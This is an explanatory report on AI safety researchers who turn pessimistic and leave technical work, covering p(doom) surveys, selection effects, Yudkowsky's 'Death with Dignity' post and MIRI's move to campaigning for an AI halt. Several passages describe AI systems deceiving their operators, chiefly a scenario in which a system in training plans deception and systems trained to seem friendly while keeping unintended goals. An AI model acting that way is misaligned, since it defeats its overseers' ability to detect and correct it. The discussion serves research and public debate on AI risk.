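# Pessimistic AI safety researchers who leave technical work, and what their leaving does to the field's risk estimates

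## Why it matters who leaves AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some researchers came to believe that nobody would solve the field's central technical problem in time, and a number of them stopped doing this work between 2020 and 2026. Several now campaign for an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, usually through international agreement. Others started different projects or withdrew from the subject.

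Their departures may also skew the evidence on how dangerous AI is. Surveys put that question to safety researchers, but the answers come only from people working in the field at the time. If alarm draws people into the field, the average estimate of the risk will be higher than it would be among a wider group that had read the same arguments. If despair also drives people out, the surveys will miss some of the highest estimates, which lowers the average. Readers can't work out the size of either effect from the average alone.

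### Alignment, technical research and p(doom)

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the worry concerns very capable systems, because developers can correct a weak system when they catch it misbehaving. With superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, they might not notice the problem or might be unable to reverse it.

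The meaning of "alignment" varies a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, uses the word for a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the work of creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that this work currently tends to focus on behaviour. This worries pessimists, because a system could behave well in every test and still have goals that nobody intended.

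Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems safe, and alignment is one part of it. Bengio and colleagues' agenda also includes tests of what a system can do, tools for monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves, and ways to prepare society for failures, but it excludes policy research. Designing a test for whether a model deceives its users is technical work, while drafting a treaty or lobbying legislators is not, even when it requires a lot of technical knowledge.

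A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably bad permanent outcome. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term suddenly mainstream and cited Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who had publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Harford also mocked the habit of making up a number when there are too many considerations to hold in one's head. The criticism is fair, because a p(doom) is a judgement that isn't based on any measurement. The questions also differ in whether they include a permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, and in whether they set a deadline. The survey paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates ranging from effectively zero to 99%, given by the computer scientists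 Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy respectively.

### Who joins

Who chooses to join a group affects the group's average belief, an effect called entry selection. Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments about AI risk fairly carefully. Afterwards, 600 put p(doom) at 2%, 250 at 20%, 100 at 50% and 50 at 95%. Their average is 16%. If only the people above 10% think the problem is serious enough to work on, the field has 400 members, and a survey of them gives an average of 37%.

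The survey would accurately report what those 400 people think, but it would provide very little information about the other 600. If all 600 had settled on 9% instead of 2%, the average for the whole thousand would rise to 20%, but the result of the field survey would still be 37%.

In practice, whether people enter AI safety depends on more than whether their risk estimate exceeds 10%. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) reports two reasons. Tsimerman was very worried about AI, in particular that it could kill everyone, which is a clear case of entry selection. He also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing, a reason that could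 also have persuaded someone with a much lower risk estimate. Gowers agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute, though he did not share Tsimerman's level of concern. He did not know how worried he ought to be, and he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

The size of the stakes makes the cut-off even less sharp. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. By that arithmetic, a person whose p(doom) is only 1% could have good reason to take up the work. So alarm makes people more likely to join, which raises the field's average p(doom), but no minimum p(doom) is required.

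Whether the field's average estimate is too high depends on why people disagree. If everyone's estimate is the truth plus random error, then the people who join are disproportionately those who overestimated the risk, and a reader should adjust their average down. But some people may be quicker to recognise a real danger. In that case, the early entrants might have both the highest and the most accurate estimates, and adjusting them down would be a mistake. Entry selection shows that the field is an unrepresentative sample of those who have considered the question, but it doesn't show who in the sample is right.

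### Who leaves

Exit selection is the effect on a group's average belief of who chooses to leave it. At the upper end of the range it works against entry selection. A person who thinks the work is hopeless has a reason to stop doing it, and people who think so will often have very high estimates. If all 50 of the people at 95% in the example gave up, the field's average would fall from 37% to 29%, although nobody had changed their mind about anything. (The numbers are invented, and a different starting distribution would give a different fall.)

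Researchers who come to think the danger was exaggerated also have a reason to find another job, and their leaving raises the average risk estimate among those who stay. Whether departures raise or lower the average overall depends on how many of the people leaving had high estimates and how many had low ones.

Some pessimists never join the field. A student might read the arguments, conclude that the chance of survival is 5% and that research won't change it, and become a nurse. That student is missing from the surveys, just as a researcher who resigns is. Strictly speaking, this is entry selection, since it concerns who joins, but it also lowers the field's average risk estimate. A known researcher who gives up may publish an explanation, but the student almost certainly won't, so a collection of cases can document only part of the missing group.

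How much weight the missing opinions deserve is debatable. Someone who decided after a month's reading that alignment was impossible, and then stopped thinking about it, knows less about the problem than someone who worked on it for ten years. But the longtime researcher has also built a career on the assumption that the problem might be solvable, which is a reason to keep believing it. A researcher who leaves after a decade is harder to discount as either inexperienced or protecting a career, so such cases are more informative than their number might suggest.

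### Two researchers at 80%

So far, this report has used "pessimist" to cover two beliefs that often go together but do not have to. The first is that the risk is high, and the second is that technical research cannot reduce it. The usual term for the second is low tractability, which means that an additional unit of work does little to improve the outcome.

Two hypothetical researchers, Ruth and Owen, both put p(doom) at 80%. Ruth says her figure would fall to 70% if the field had 1,000 more technical researchers. She thinks companies are skipping safety work that people already know how to do, and that the extra researchers would get some of it done. Owen says his would stay at 80%. He thinks alignment needs decades of basic theory, that companies will build superintelligence within a few years, and that no plausible number of recruits could finish the theory in time.

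Ruth's ten percentage points, divided equally among the 1,000 researchers, come to 0.01 points each. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 800,000 expected lives per researcher, so she has a strong reason to stay. Owen's share is zero. If he also thinks that an international halt would reduce the risk to 30%, he has a strong reason to leave and campaign for one. A survey taken before he leaves would include both of their answers of 80%, but one taken afterwards would include only Ruth's.

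Owen could even believe that the research does harm, for instance because it makes dangerous systems easier to sell or reassures people who ought to be alarmed. On that view, the tractability of technical work is negative, and he should leave even if he has no other useful work to do.

Elliott Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that the case for working on AI safety depends on the chance that the work makes a difference, rather than on the chance of catastrophe itself. A Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for a vast benefit that he is almost certainly unable to deliver. In Thornley's version, God will flip a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell, and the stranger offers to fix the result. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because doing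 so would almost certainly not change the result. Thornley still thinks an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to matter, partly because most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is a reason to seek influence, so Owen could accept it and still give up technical research.

In the discussion under the post, participants distinguished what one person can do from what a government can do. It is fairly safe to assume that a government can still make a difference when the risk is high. Participants thought the same assumption about a particular individual was doubtful enough that it should be stated explicitly. Owen, for example, thinks states could avert the disaster but his own research could not.

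Researchers who think a treaty would do more for safety than research will not necessarily leave research. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term. He went into the theory anyway because he thinks the problem needs everyone's help. The useful comparison for a researcher with his training is how much he can add to each effort, and a mathematician may well add more to the theory than to a campaign for a treaty.

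Some people do hold Owen's view. In a short post about the debate over pausing AI, collected in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that a number of people now seemed to think technical progress on alignment was hopeless, and that this was part of the reason the AI safety movement had shifted its focus away from the technical problem. He thought the position unreasonable. It requires confidence about every line of research, including those that nobody has tried yet.

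High risk and low tractability tend to go together when risk estimates are extreme. The log odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a given amount of research lowers the log odds of doom by 0.1, wherever they start. That would reduce a 50% risk by 2.5 percentage points, an 80% risk by 1.6 points, and a 99% risk by only 0.1. A researcher at 80% would then have nearly two-thirds as much to work for as one at 50%, and the incentive would almost disappear only very near 100%. The constant shift is a simplifying assumption, and a researcher at 99% who believed that a single missing idea would solve the problem should work harder than anyone. Still, the calculation suggests that exit selection will mostly remove extreme estimates and leave many that are merely high.

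The same calculation gives a gain of 0.1 points at 1%. A contributor to the forum thread *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk* suggested that if AI safety is either easy or almost impossible, it may be better to work on something else, such as global coordination or the rationality of leaders.

### What counts as leaving

A pessimistic researcher who quits a job may move to advocacy, campaigning for a halt or trying to persuade politicians and the public. Organisations can make the same move. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned from technical research towards policy and communications in mid-2023, according to its own *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The researcher may instead take up a project that is neither technical safety research nor campaigning, hoping it will help by some other route, or may stop working on the subject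 entirely.

The remaining possibility is that the researcher has left an employer but carried on with the research. Someone who resigns from an AI company in protest and continues the same experiments at a university or nonprofit has not left technical work, so their p(doom), however high, still belongs in the field's average. Only withdrawals and moves to advocacy or other projects are departures from technical work. Newspapers tend to report all of these, including changes of employer, as people quitting AI safety, so a count based on headlines would be too high.

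Whether a survey loses someone's answer also depends on its sampling frame, the list of people it is sent to. A survey sent to people who recently published technical papers will miss a researcher who now runs a campaign. One sent to everyone at a conference on AI risk may well reach that campaigner, and would probably miss only someone who has withdrawn from the field altogether.

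## Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 post "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, announced on the online forum LessWrong that the institute had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". According to MIRI's own account, it had turned to alignment around 2003 because of him, so few people had thought about the problem for longer. He now believed that nobody would solve alignment in time. His post is the fullest written argument about how to act when you expect to fail. In it, he advised people who agreed with him to keep working.

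### Why he expected failure

MIRI had not solved alignment, and Yudkowsky did not think anyone else was about to. He dismissed the proposals of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, as far too complicated to work before a company built something lethal. He had more respect for Chris Olah, who tries to work out what neural networks are doing from the numbers inside them, but he expected the work to come too late.

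Yudkowsky described a scenario in which someone at the AI company DeepMind uses Olah's methods and warns that a system in training might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, and nobody knows, because finding a bad plan inside a system doesn't tell you how to build a system without one. The managers carry on because the warning is uncertain and their competitors are close behind, and soon the warning sign disappears. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

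This story rests on Yudkowsky's technical claim that developers can train a system to appear friendly, but that this would not give it motives that stayed friendly once its abilities reached far beyond the situations it had met in training.

He published a longer list of reasons that June in *AGI Ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He denied there that alignment was impossible in principle, and thought people could probably achieve it if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice. He also set a low standard for success, and would accept any method that gave a significant chance of leaving any survivors at all.

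Yudkowsky's pessimism depends on how much time is left and how well people will use it, and other researchers judged both differently. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, put the chance of success at about 30%. She thought a fairly good theory of deep learning would probably exist within a decade, and that the most dangerous systems might take longer to arrive than Yudkowsky expected. The April post does little to settle this disagreement, and it covers Christiano's research in one sentence.

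### Counting progress in bits

People who accept Yudkowsky's forecast have a problem with motivation. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, people who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of working will often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. They might lie in bed depressed, or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. The summary gives three remedies: they can change their psychology, which is hard, persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, or change their goal.

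Yudkowsky argued that people should aim to increase humanity's log odds of survival, rather than aim for survival itself, which he thought would almost certainly not happen. He called the log odds "dignity" and measured them in bits, with each additional bit doubling the odds.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
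| 33.3% | 1 to 2 | 50% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 0.02% | 0.01 |

On this scale, going from one chance in three to one in two counts the same as going from 0.01% to about 0.02%. A project can therefore earn a full bit with no visible difference to the percentage. Starting from 0.01%, about 13.3 bits would bring the chance of survival to 50%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that with enough dignity people would live, but he warned readers not to set their hearts on it.

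Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims and disliked most of his wording, but he liked the unit, log odds of survival. He imagined a theoretical breakthrough that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In log odds, that is a gain of about 1.2 bits by Christiano's figures and about 1.0 by Yudkowsky's, so they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helps, although the percentages make it sound as though they don't. They disagree mainly about how high the risk was before it.

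Another commenter objected that someone who maximised average log odds would turn down some gambles that improve humanity's overall chance of survival. Suppose a gamble gives humanity either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, with equal probability. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5%, but the average of the two log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%. Such a person might even avoid learning how bad the situation was, because the news could lower their average. Yudkowsky replied that in the long run one should maximise the plain probability of survival. Log odds were a guide for the short run, while the chance was low and there would be many more opportunities to improve it. He compared this to a gambler who stakes only a fraction of their money on each bet because they expect to bet again.

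### Why a pessimist might work less

Percentage points still matter to anyone deciding how much of their life to give up for the cause. If L is the natural logarithm of the odds of survival, the probability of survival is p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and dp/dL = p(1 − p). A small gain in log odds therefore raises the probability by about p(1 − p) times that gain. This multiplier is 0.25 when the chance of survival is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 1%, so the same small gain raises the probability about 1/25 as much at 1% as at 50%. At 0.01%, it raises the probability about 1/2,500 as much.

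Suppose a researcher could add 0.01 to the log odds of humanity's survival by working sixty hours a week instead of forty for a year. The extra hours would raise the chance of survival by 0.25 percentage points if she thinks it is 50%, but by only about 0.01 points if she thinks it is 1%. She would lose the same sleep and the same evenings with her children either way. She could reasonably work the extra hours in the first case and refuse in the second, while wanting humanity to survive just as much.

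Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, and that he had knowingly burned himself out to some degree. He said he was now taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard".

The calculation doesn't justify stopping altogether. Even the 0.01 points from that year of overtime come to roughly 800,000 lives in expectation.

The figure of 25 still assumes that extra work shifts the log odds by a constant amount, but one commenter described a model in which it does. In this model, alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some unknown threshold. The quality is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly fat tails), and extra work moves the whole curve up. Each unit of improvement then adds the same amount to the log odds, however high the threshold is. With a normal distribution, the gain in probability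 would be about 15 times smaller at 1% than at 50%, instead of 25 times smaller. The pessimist still has less reason to work overtime, but how much less depends on the shape of the distribution, which nobody has measured.

### What he told pessimists not to do

Yudkowsky wrote much of the post as answers to an imaginary questioner, who first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and no longer fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he answers, because giving up would not increase the log odds of survival.

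He objected just as firmly to people who pick an unlikely scheme and act as if it will work, on the grounds that everyone is dead otherwise. His most basic objection was that humanity would not survive this way. If it did survive, he expected it to be because something turned out easier than he thought, in a way nobody had predicted, and people who had kept an accurate picture of the situation were ready to use it. He added that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. When they meet another discouraging fact, they assume it away for the same reason. Someone who makes four such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.16% chance of being real, and is using up money and goodwill that would have been useful in the other 99.84% of cases.

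Yudkowsky also told readers not to panic in public or lie about the danger, because they needed to be ready for an unexpected chance. Panic would make belief in the danger look foolish, and lying would leave people unable to trust each other when an opportunity came and they needed to coordinate. He also ruled out unethical acts meant to save the world, because they would almost certainly fail and would harm the people doing useful work.

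Some readers thought he had overlooked policy. One argued that if the chance of solving alignment was about 0%, people should try to stop companies from building AGI, and estimated that a serious attempt would have an over 50% chance of success. Others were doubtful, because the United States had suspended federal funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which are much easier to restrict than AGI, and had dropped the suspension after three years. The 50% was a guess, but MIRI itself later moved to policy and communications.

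### The April Fool's joke

The April 1 date and the title made many readers unsure whether Yudkowsky meant any of it. He added to the confusion at the end, where a questioner asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. He answers that of course it is, or rather a preview of what he might need to say if things ever got that desperate. When the questioner asks how to decide which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true.

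One commenter suspected Yudkowsky of using the joke to make extreme claims without having to defend them. Another said that if he believed things were this desperate, telling readers it was a joke would be a lie. Yudkowsky answered that a lie is meant to deceive.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, then wrote a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, endorsed. Bensinger explained that only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, though "0%" was a loose way of speaking. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's outlook or estimate. In Bensinger's survey of researchers the year before, the five respondents from MIRI had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

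Bensinger also mentioned that in 2014, according to the *Financial Times*, Soares saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Despite this low estimate, Soares took on more of the work and went on to run the institute.

Yudkowsky gave no exact figure for the chance of survival. Bensinger would have been shocked by a figure as low as one in a billion, but could believe one in 100,000 (0.001%). The difference between 1% and 0.001% matters because, by the earlier formula, a small gain in log odds raises the chance of survival about 1,000 times less at the lower figure.

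### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted the goal of raising the log odds but thought the slogan would discourage people from pursuing it. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he wrote that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. The phrase suggested resignation to him, although the strategy called for effort.

Ladish took his replacement from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost certainly lose. It is better to work out which cards, known as outs, could still win the game, and to play so that drawing one of them will win it. The player knows that defeat is likely but keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over. In AI safety, Ladish expected most of the effort to go into finding outs, such as new approaches to alignment or policies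 that would gain time.

Commenters objected that safety researchers, unlike card players, can't list their outs, so someone who plays for the only out they can see may ruin several they haven't noticed. One imagined a hundred people doing this separately and getting in each other's way. Another pointed out that in a game the worst win is still better than any defeat, so a player should sacrifice anything for a slightly better chance of winning. In life, a drastic measure might be justified if it improved the odds of survival by 2%, but not if it improved them by only 0.02%.

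Ladish took these risks seriously, but he thought the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans was a bigger problem than the dangerous plans a few might make. He was very confident that Yudkowsky's framing was bad for him personally, and much less sure that his own would suit people in general. Both men wanted pessimists to do the same things but disagreed about which framing would keep them doing so. Neither offered evidence beyond his own experience and some conversations.

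### Readers who despaired and readers who joined

The post upset a lot of people. One reader wrote that it had brought them to tears. Another could see no way to face the facts without feeling terrible, and was going out drinking. Someone else began to wonder whether to live purely for pleasure. A critic knew of three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about it. But at least one reader felt calmer for having read something so frank.

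None of these readers reported leaving a research job or withdrawing from the field as the Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma later did. The closest case among established researchers came from Ladish, who said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their motivation. Ladish was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was. The researcher was apparently still working, and blamed Yudkowsky's general message more than this post.

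The post may have kept some people from entering the field. A final-year computer science student at MIT wrote that it had convinced them and one of two friends not to work on AI or alignment. The student reasoned that trying was hopeless if Yudkowsky was right, so the only hope was that he was wrong and the problem was easy. Christiano replied that many people in the field thought Yudkowsky wildly overconfident and still took the problem seriously. Later in the discussion, the student was choosing between a cryptocurrency company and a master's degree in AI, so the decision may not have been final.

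More readers described the opposite reaction. One, who had assumed the experts had alignment under control, now planned to spend four days finding out whether they could contribute anything. At least two others said the post had changed what they planned to do with their lives. About a year later, a commenter who had been talking to newcomers guessed that most people who had entered alignment since April 2022 had done so mainly because of the post. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that quite unlikely, but Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said newcomers mentioned it to him more often than any other post.

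The evidence, all of it anecdotal, suggests that the post brought more alarmed people into the field than it drove out, which would have raised the field's average p(doom). But people who left may be underrepresented, because those who joined kept talking to people like Habryka, while anyone who read the post, despaired and changed careers had little reason to come back and comment.

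## MIRI's move from research to campaigning for a halt

When Yudkowsky told pessimists to keep working, in April 2022, MIRI had already given up on the research its leaders had believed in most and had not yet found a replacement. The campaign for a halt came later. In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in a strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI published its reasons at each stage, so readers can see what changed its leaders' minds and which of their beliefs stayed the same.

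### From mathematics to software

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on what it called Agent Foundations, a mathematical study of reasoning systems. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, whereas simple theories treat an agent as separate from its world, as a chess player is from the board. Because the system is smaller than the world, it can't hold a complete model of it, and it may also have to reason about itself. MIRI's researchers wanted mathematics that worked for agents in this position. One of their results, logical induction, concerns how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

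In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares called the aim of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. MIRI did not expect the work to produce a design for a safe system. Soares used infinity as an example. At ten he was confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he was no longer confused, because later mathematicians had worked out the right concepts and he could learn them. He thought that people who talked about "aiming" a powerful AI, himself included, were still as confused as the mathematicians of 1700.

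Soares was in a hurry because companies can build a powerful system without understanding it. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding, and although natural selection favoured passing on genes, humans now eat ice cream and use birth control. The standard way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score. Soares worried that this process might likewise produce a very capable system whose goals were different from the ones its developers had trained it for.

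In 2017 MIRI began a second research programme alongside Agent Foundations. Its most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand from the start. Staff built software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and kept the results secret by default. Part of the programme's appeal was that it could move faster, since it could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas only an unusual kind of mathematician could contribute to Agent Foundations. In 2018 Soares described MIRI's overall goal as "difficult, but possible", and nobody on the team expected the new research to end soon.

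### What failed in 2020

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep giving it most of their effort. He acknowledged that he knew little about why it had failed. The team might have carried out a good idea badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the theory might have been wrong. Outsiders could not judge because MIRI had kept the technical details private.

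Soares was more certain that the work was going too slowly. An alignment solution is only useful if it is ready before the first dangerous system. By that reasoning, a project that would succeed in thirty years is worth abandoning if AGI is likely in fifteen, even if nothing else is wrong with it.

Some staff left MIRI for other work, while others tried to rescue the programme or moved to new experiments. Work on Agent Foundations continued. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher whose publications the 2020 update listed, later moved to safety research at Anthropic.

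The update also raised the possibility that MIRI would, in the long term, house several different approaches to alignment, commit to an entirely new one, or carry ideas from the failed programme into its next plans. All of these options were alignment research, and campaigning for a halt was not among them. Yet MIRI's research leaders were already quite pessimistic about most of other groups' proposals, and had now lost faith in their own. They believed that the danger was great and that no existing line of research was likely to remove it, and they responded by looking for a better one.

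The search lasted through 2021 and 2022. MIRI supported some research on a smaller scale, helped set up a shared office for other safety organisations, debated researchers who disagreed with it, and wrote up its views, including *AGI Ruin*. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone" and could only prepare for some unknown miracle. His post about log odds the next spring advised people in that situation. According to MIRI, its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, the highest and lowest figures between 2019 and 2023.

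Bourgon later explained that MIRI had not turned to governments sooner because the obstacles to an international agreement were so obvious. Until recently, MIRI had much more hope in using alignment itself to stop dangerous AI from spreading. People would first learn to align a powerful system, then use it to deal with other AI systems. MIRI kept preferring this route even though researchers were making barely any of the technical progress it required.

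### Why the halt began to look better than research

According to Bourgon, MIRI became less hopeful in 2023 that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about persuading the public and governments.

The first change came partly from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected. This suggested to them that AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one person who said 52. MIRI also thought that most people in the field were working on problems other than the central one, or assuming away its hardest parts.

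The failure of MIRI's own programme is weak evidence that a different team with a different idea would fail, because Soares could not say whether the idea or the execution had been at fault. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* argued more broadly that great scientists have sometimes solved problems that had looked hopeless, often suddenly, so a bleak situation today is not much evidence of a bleak situation in several years. The commenter also suspected that MIRI had become attached to its own framing of the problem and had concluded that alignment was doomed because work within that framing was stuck. That suspicion could well be correct. MIRI could still answer that a sudden breakthrough is possible but that nobody should rely on one arriving within nine years.

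The evidence for the second change was public. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. His article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, wrote that it led to some worried questions at a White House press briefing. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to prevent AI from causing human extinction, as it should with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. In December Bourgon attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom). Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted that at the start of the year.

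All this showed that important people were willing to listen, but not that they wanted a halt. The companies whose leaders signed the statement went on building more capable systems. Bourgon himself wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

So the decision came from a comparison between two poor options. Imagine a researcher who thought in 2020 that alignment research had a 4% chance of saving humanity and that governments had a 0.5% chance of halting AI in time. By the end of 2023 she puts the figures at 2% and 3%. If these are the only two ways to survive and they don't overlap, her p(doom) has gone from 95.5% to 95%, which a survey would hardly register. But suppose her own work would raise either chance by the same small fraction of its current value. Research was then eight times as useful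 as campaigning in 2020, and by 2023 campaigning was one and a half times as useful as research. (These numbers are invented, and MIRI published no such calculation.)

MIRI's leaders had been very pessimistic for years while they did research, Soares since at least 2014. MIRI's overall pessimism had eased slightly when it put research second. Bourgon wrote in January 2024 that the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year before.

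MIRI's history complicates the idea of exit selection because it suggests that people with an extreme p(doom) can keep doing technical work for a decade, until another kind of work starts to look better. If so, knowing whose p(doom) has passed some level isn't enough to predict who will leave. Other people who reason the same way would tend to leave when political change seems more achievable, which may have little to do with how frightened they are.

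### The campaign MIRI planned

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", a set of legal powers and controls over computing hardware that would let them stop dangerous projects quickly if they later decided to.

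MIRI thinks that never building superintelligence would be a tragedy, so it wants the halt to end once people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from reckless or malicious users. Soares and Yudkowsky hold the more unusual view that humans should not attempt alignment at all at their current level of intelligence. They think people should first find ways to enhance human minds, for instance by copying a brain into a computer, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

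A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why, in that case, MIRI didn't put its effort into enhancing minds directly. Another replied that copying a brain was probably many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away, so the halt had to come first. This reply doesn't answer the first reader's best point, which is that if a halt turned out to be short or fragile, a field of brain researchers ready to use it would help, and someone would have to start building that field now.

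Duleba's main audience was policymakers, their staff and the advisers they trust, particularly people with experience in national security. She also wanted to reach the general public, because elected politicians pay attention to what voters ask for. She rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic, save up credibility and avoid sounding strange. She wrote that many other organisations were already taking that approach, and that a lot of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also thought that audiences were tired of being manipulated, and that only the full message could motivate a request as large as a worldwide shutdown.

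The argument about tone stems from a disagreement about whether partial measures help. A conventional lobbyist might get a reporting requirement passed this year, use what it reveals to argue for inspections, and have something much stricter in ten years. Duleba expected the usual bargaining to weaken a strong law until it was ineffective. If superintelligence kills everyone unless development stops, a law that slows one country's companies by six months saves nobody by itself, though it could allow time to pass a stronger one. MIRI asks for an off-switch in much the same hope. Someone who thinks the danger comes in degrees, or that there are ten years left, has good reason to prefer the lobbyist's approach.

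MIRI decided not to organise protests, though some of its staff attended them as individuals. It also left demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others, because it believed it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities that worried it most.

The move was slow. At the start of 2024 the communications team was just Duleba and Rob Bensinger, and it hired three more people by the end of April. One of them, Howe, described what went wrong that year in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. Everyone agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but not about how an ordinary reader would take the argument. The senior staff knew the ways clever technical people misunderstand MIRI, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to people who struggle with technical arguments. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. Duleba concluded that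 this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing anything, and tried to settle it through long conversations with people with varying knowledge of AI. The new website missed its planned launch dates, and Duleba stepped back from managing the team at the end of the year.

Money is not an obvious explanation for MIRI's change of course, because MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would pay for a campaign. It projected that it would spend $5.6 million in 2024 and finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. Spending rose to about $7.1 million in 2025, and that winter MIRI tried to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years.

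### The research manager's dissent

Bourgon's announcement included a footnote from a colleague who disagreed with it and signed only as "Lisa". This was Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanked by full name for commenting on the post. Stewart introduced her in April 2024 as the manager of MIRI's research programme.

Thiergart accepted that public communication could help in the short term. In the longer term, she thought research was what MIRI could do better than other organisations, and that it should keep a substantial focus there and hire more people to do experiments. She wanted research that would support regulation, for example by working out which measurements a safety standard should use and how to make them properly, rather than a return to the 2017 programme.

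Thiergart also disagreed with Bourgon and Duleba about whom to persuade. They wanted to reach policymakers and the public, while she wanted technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

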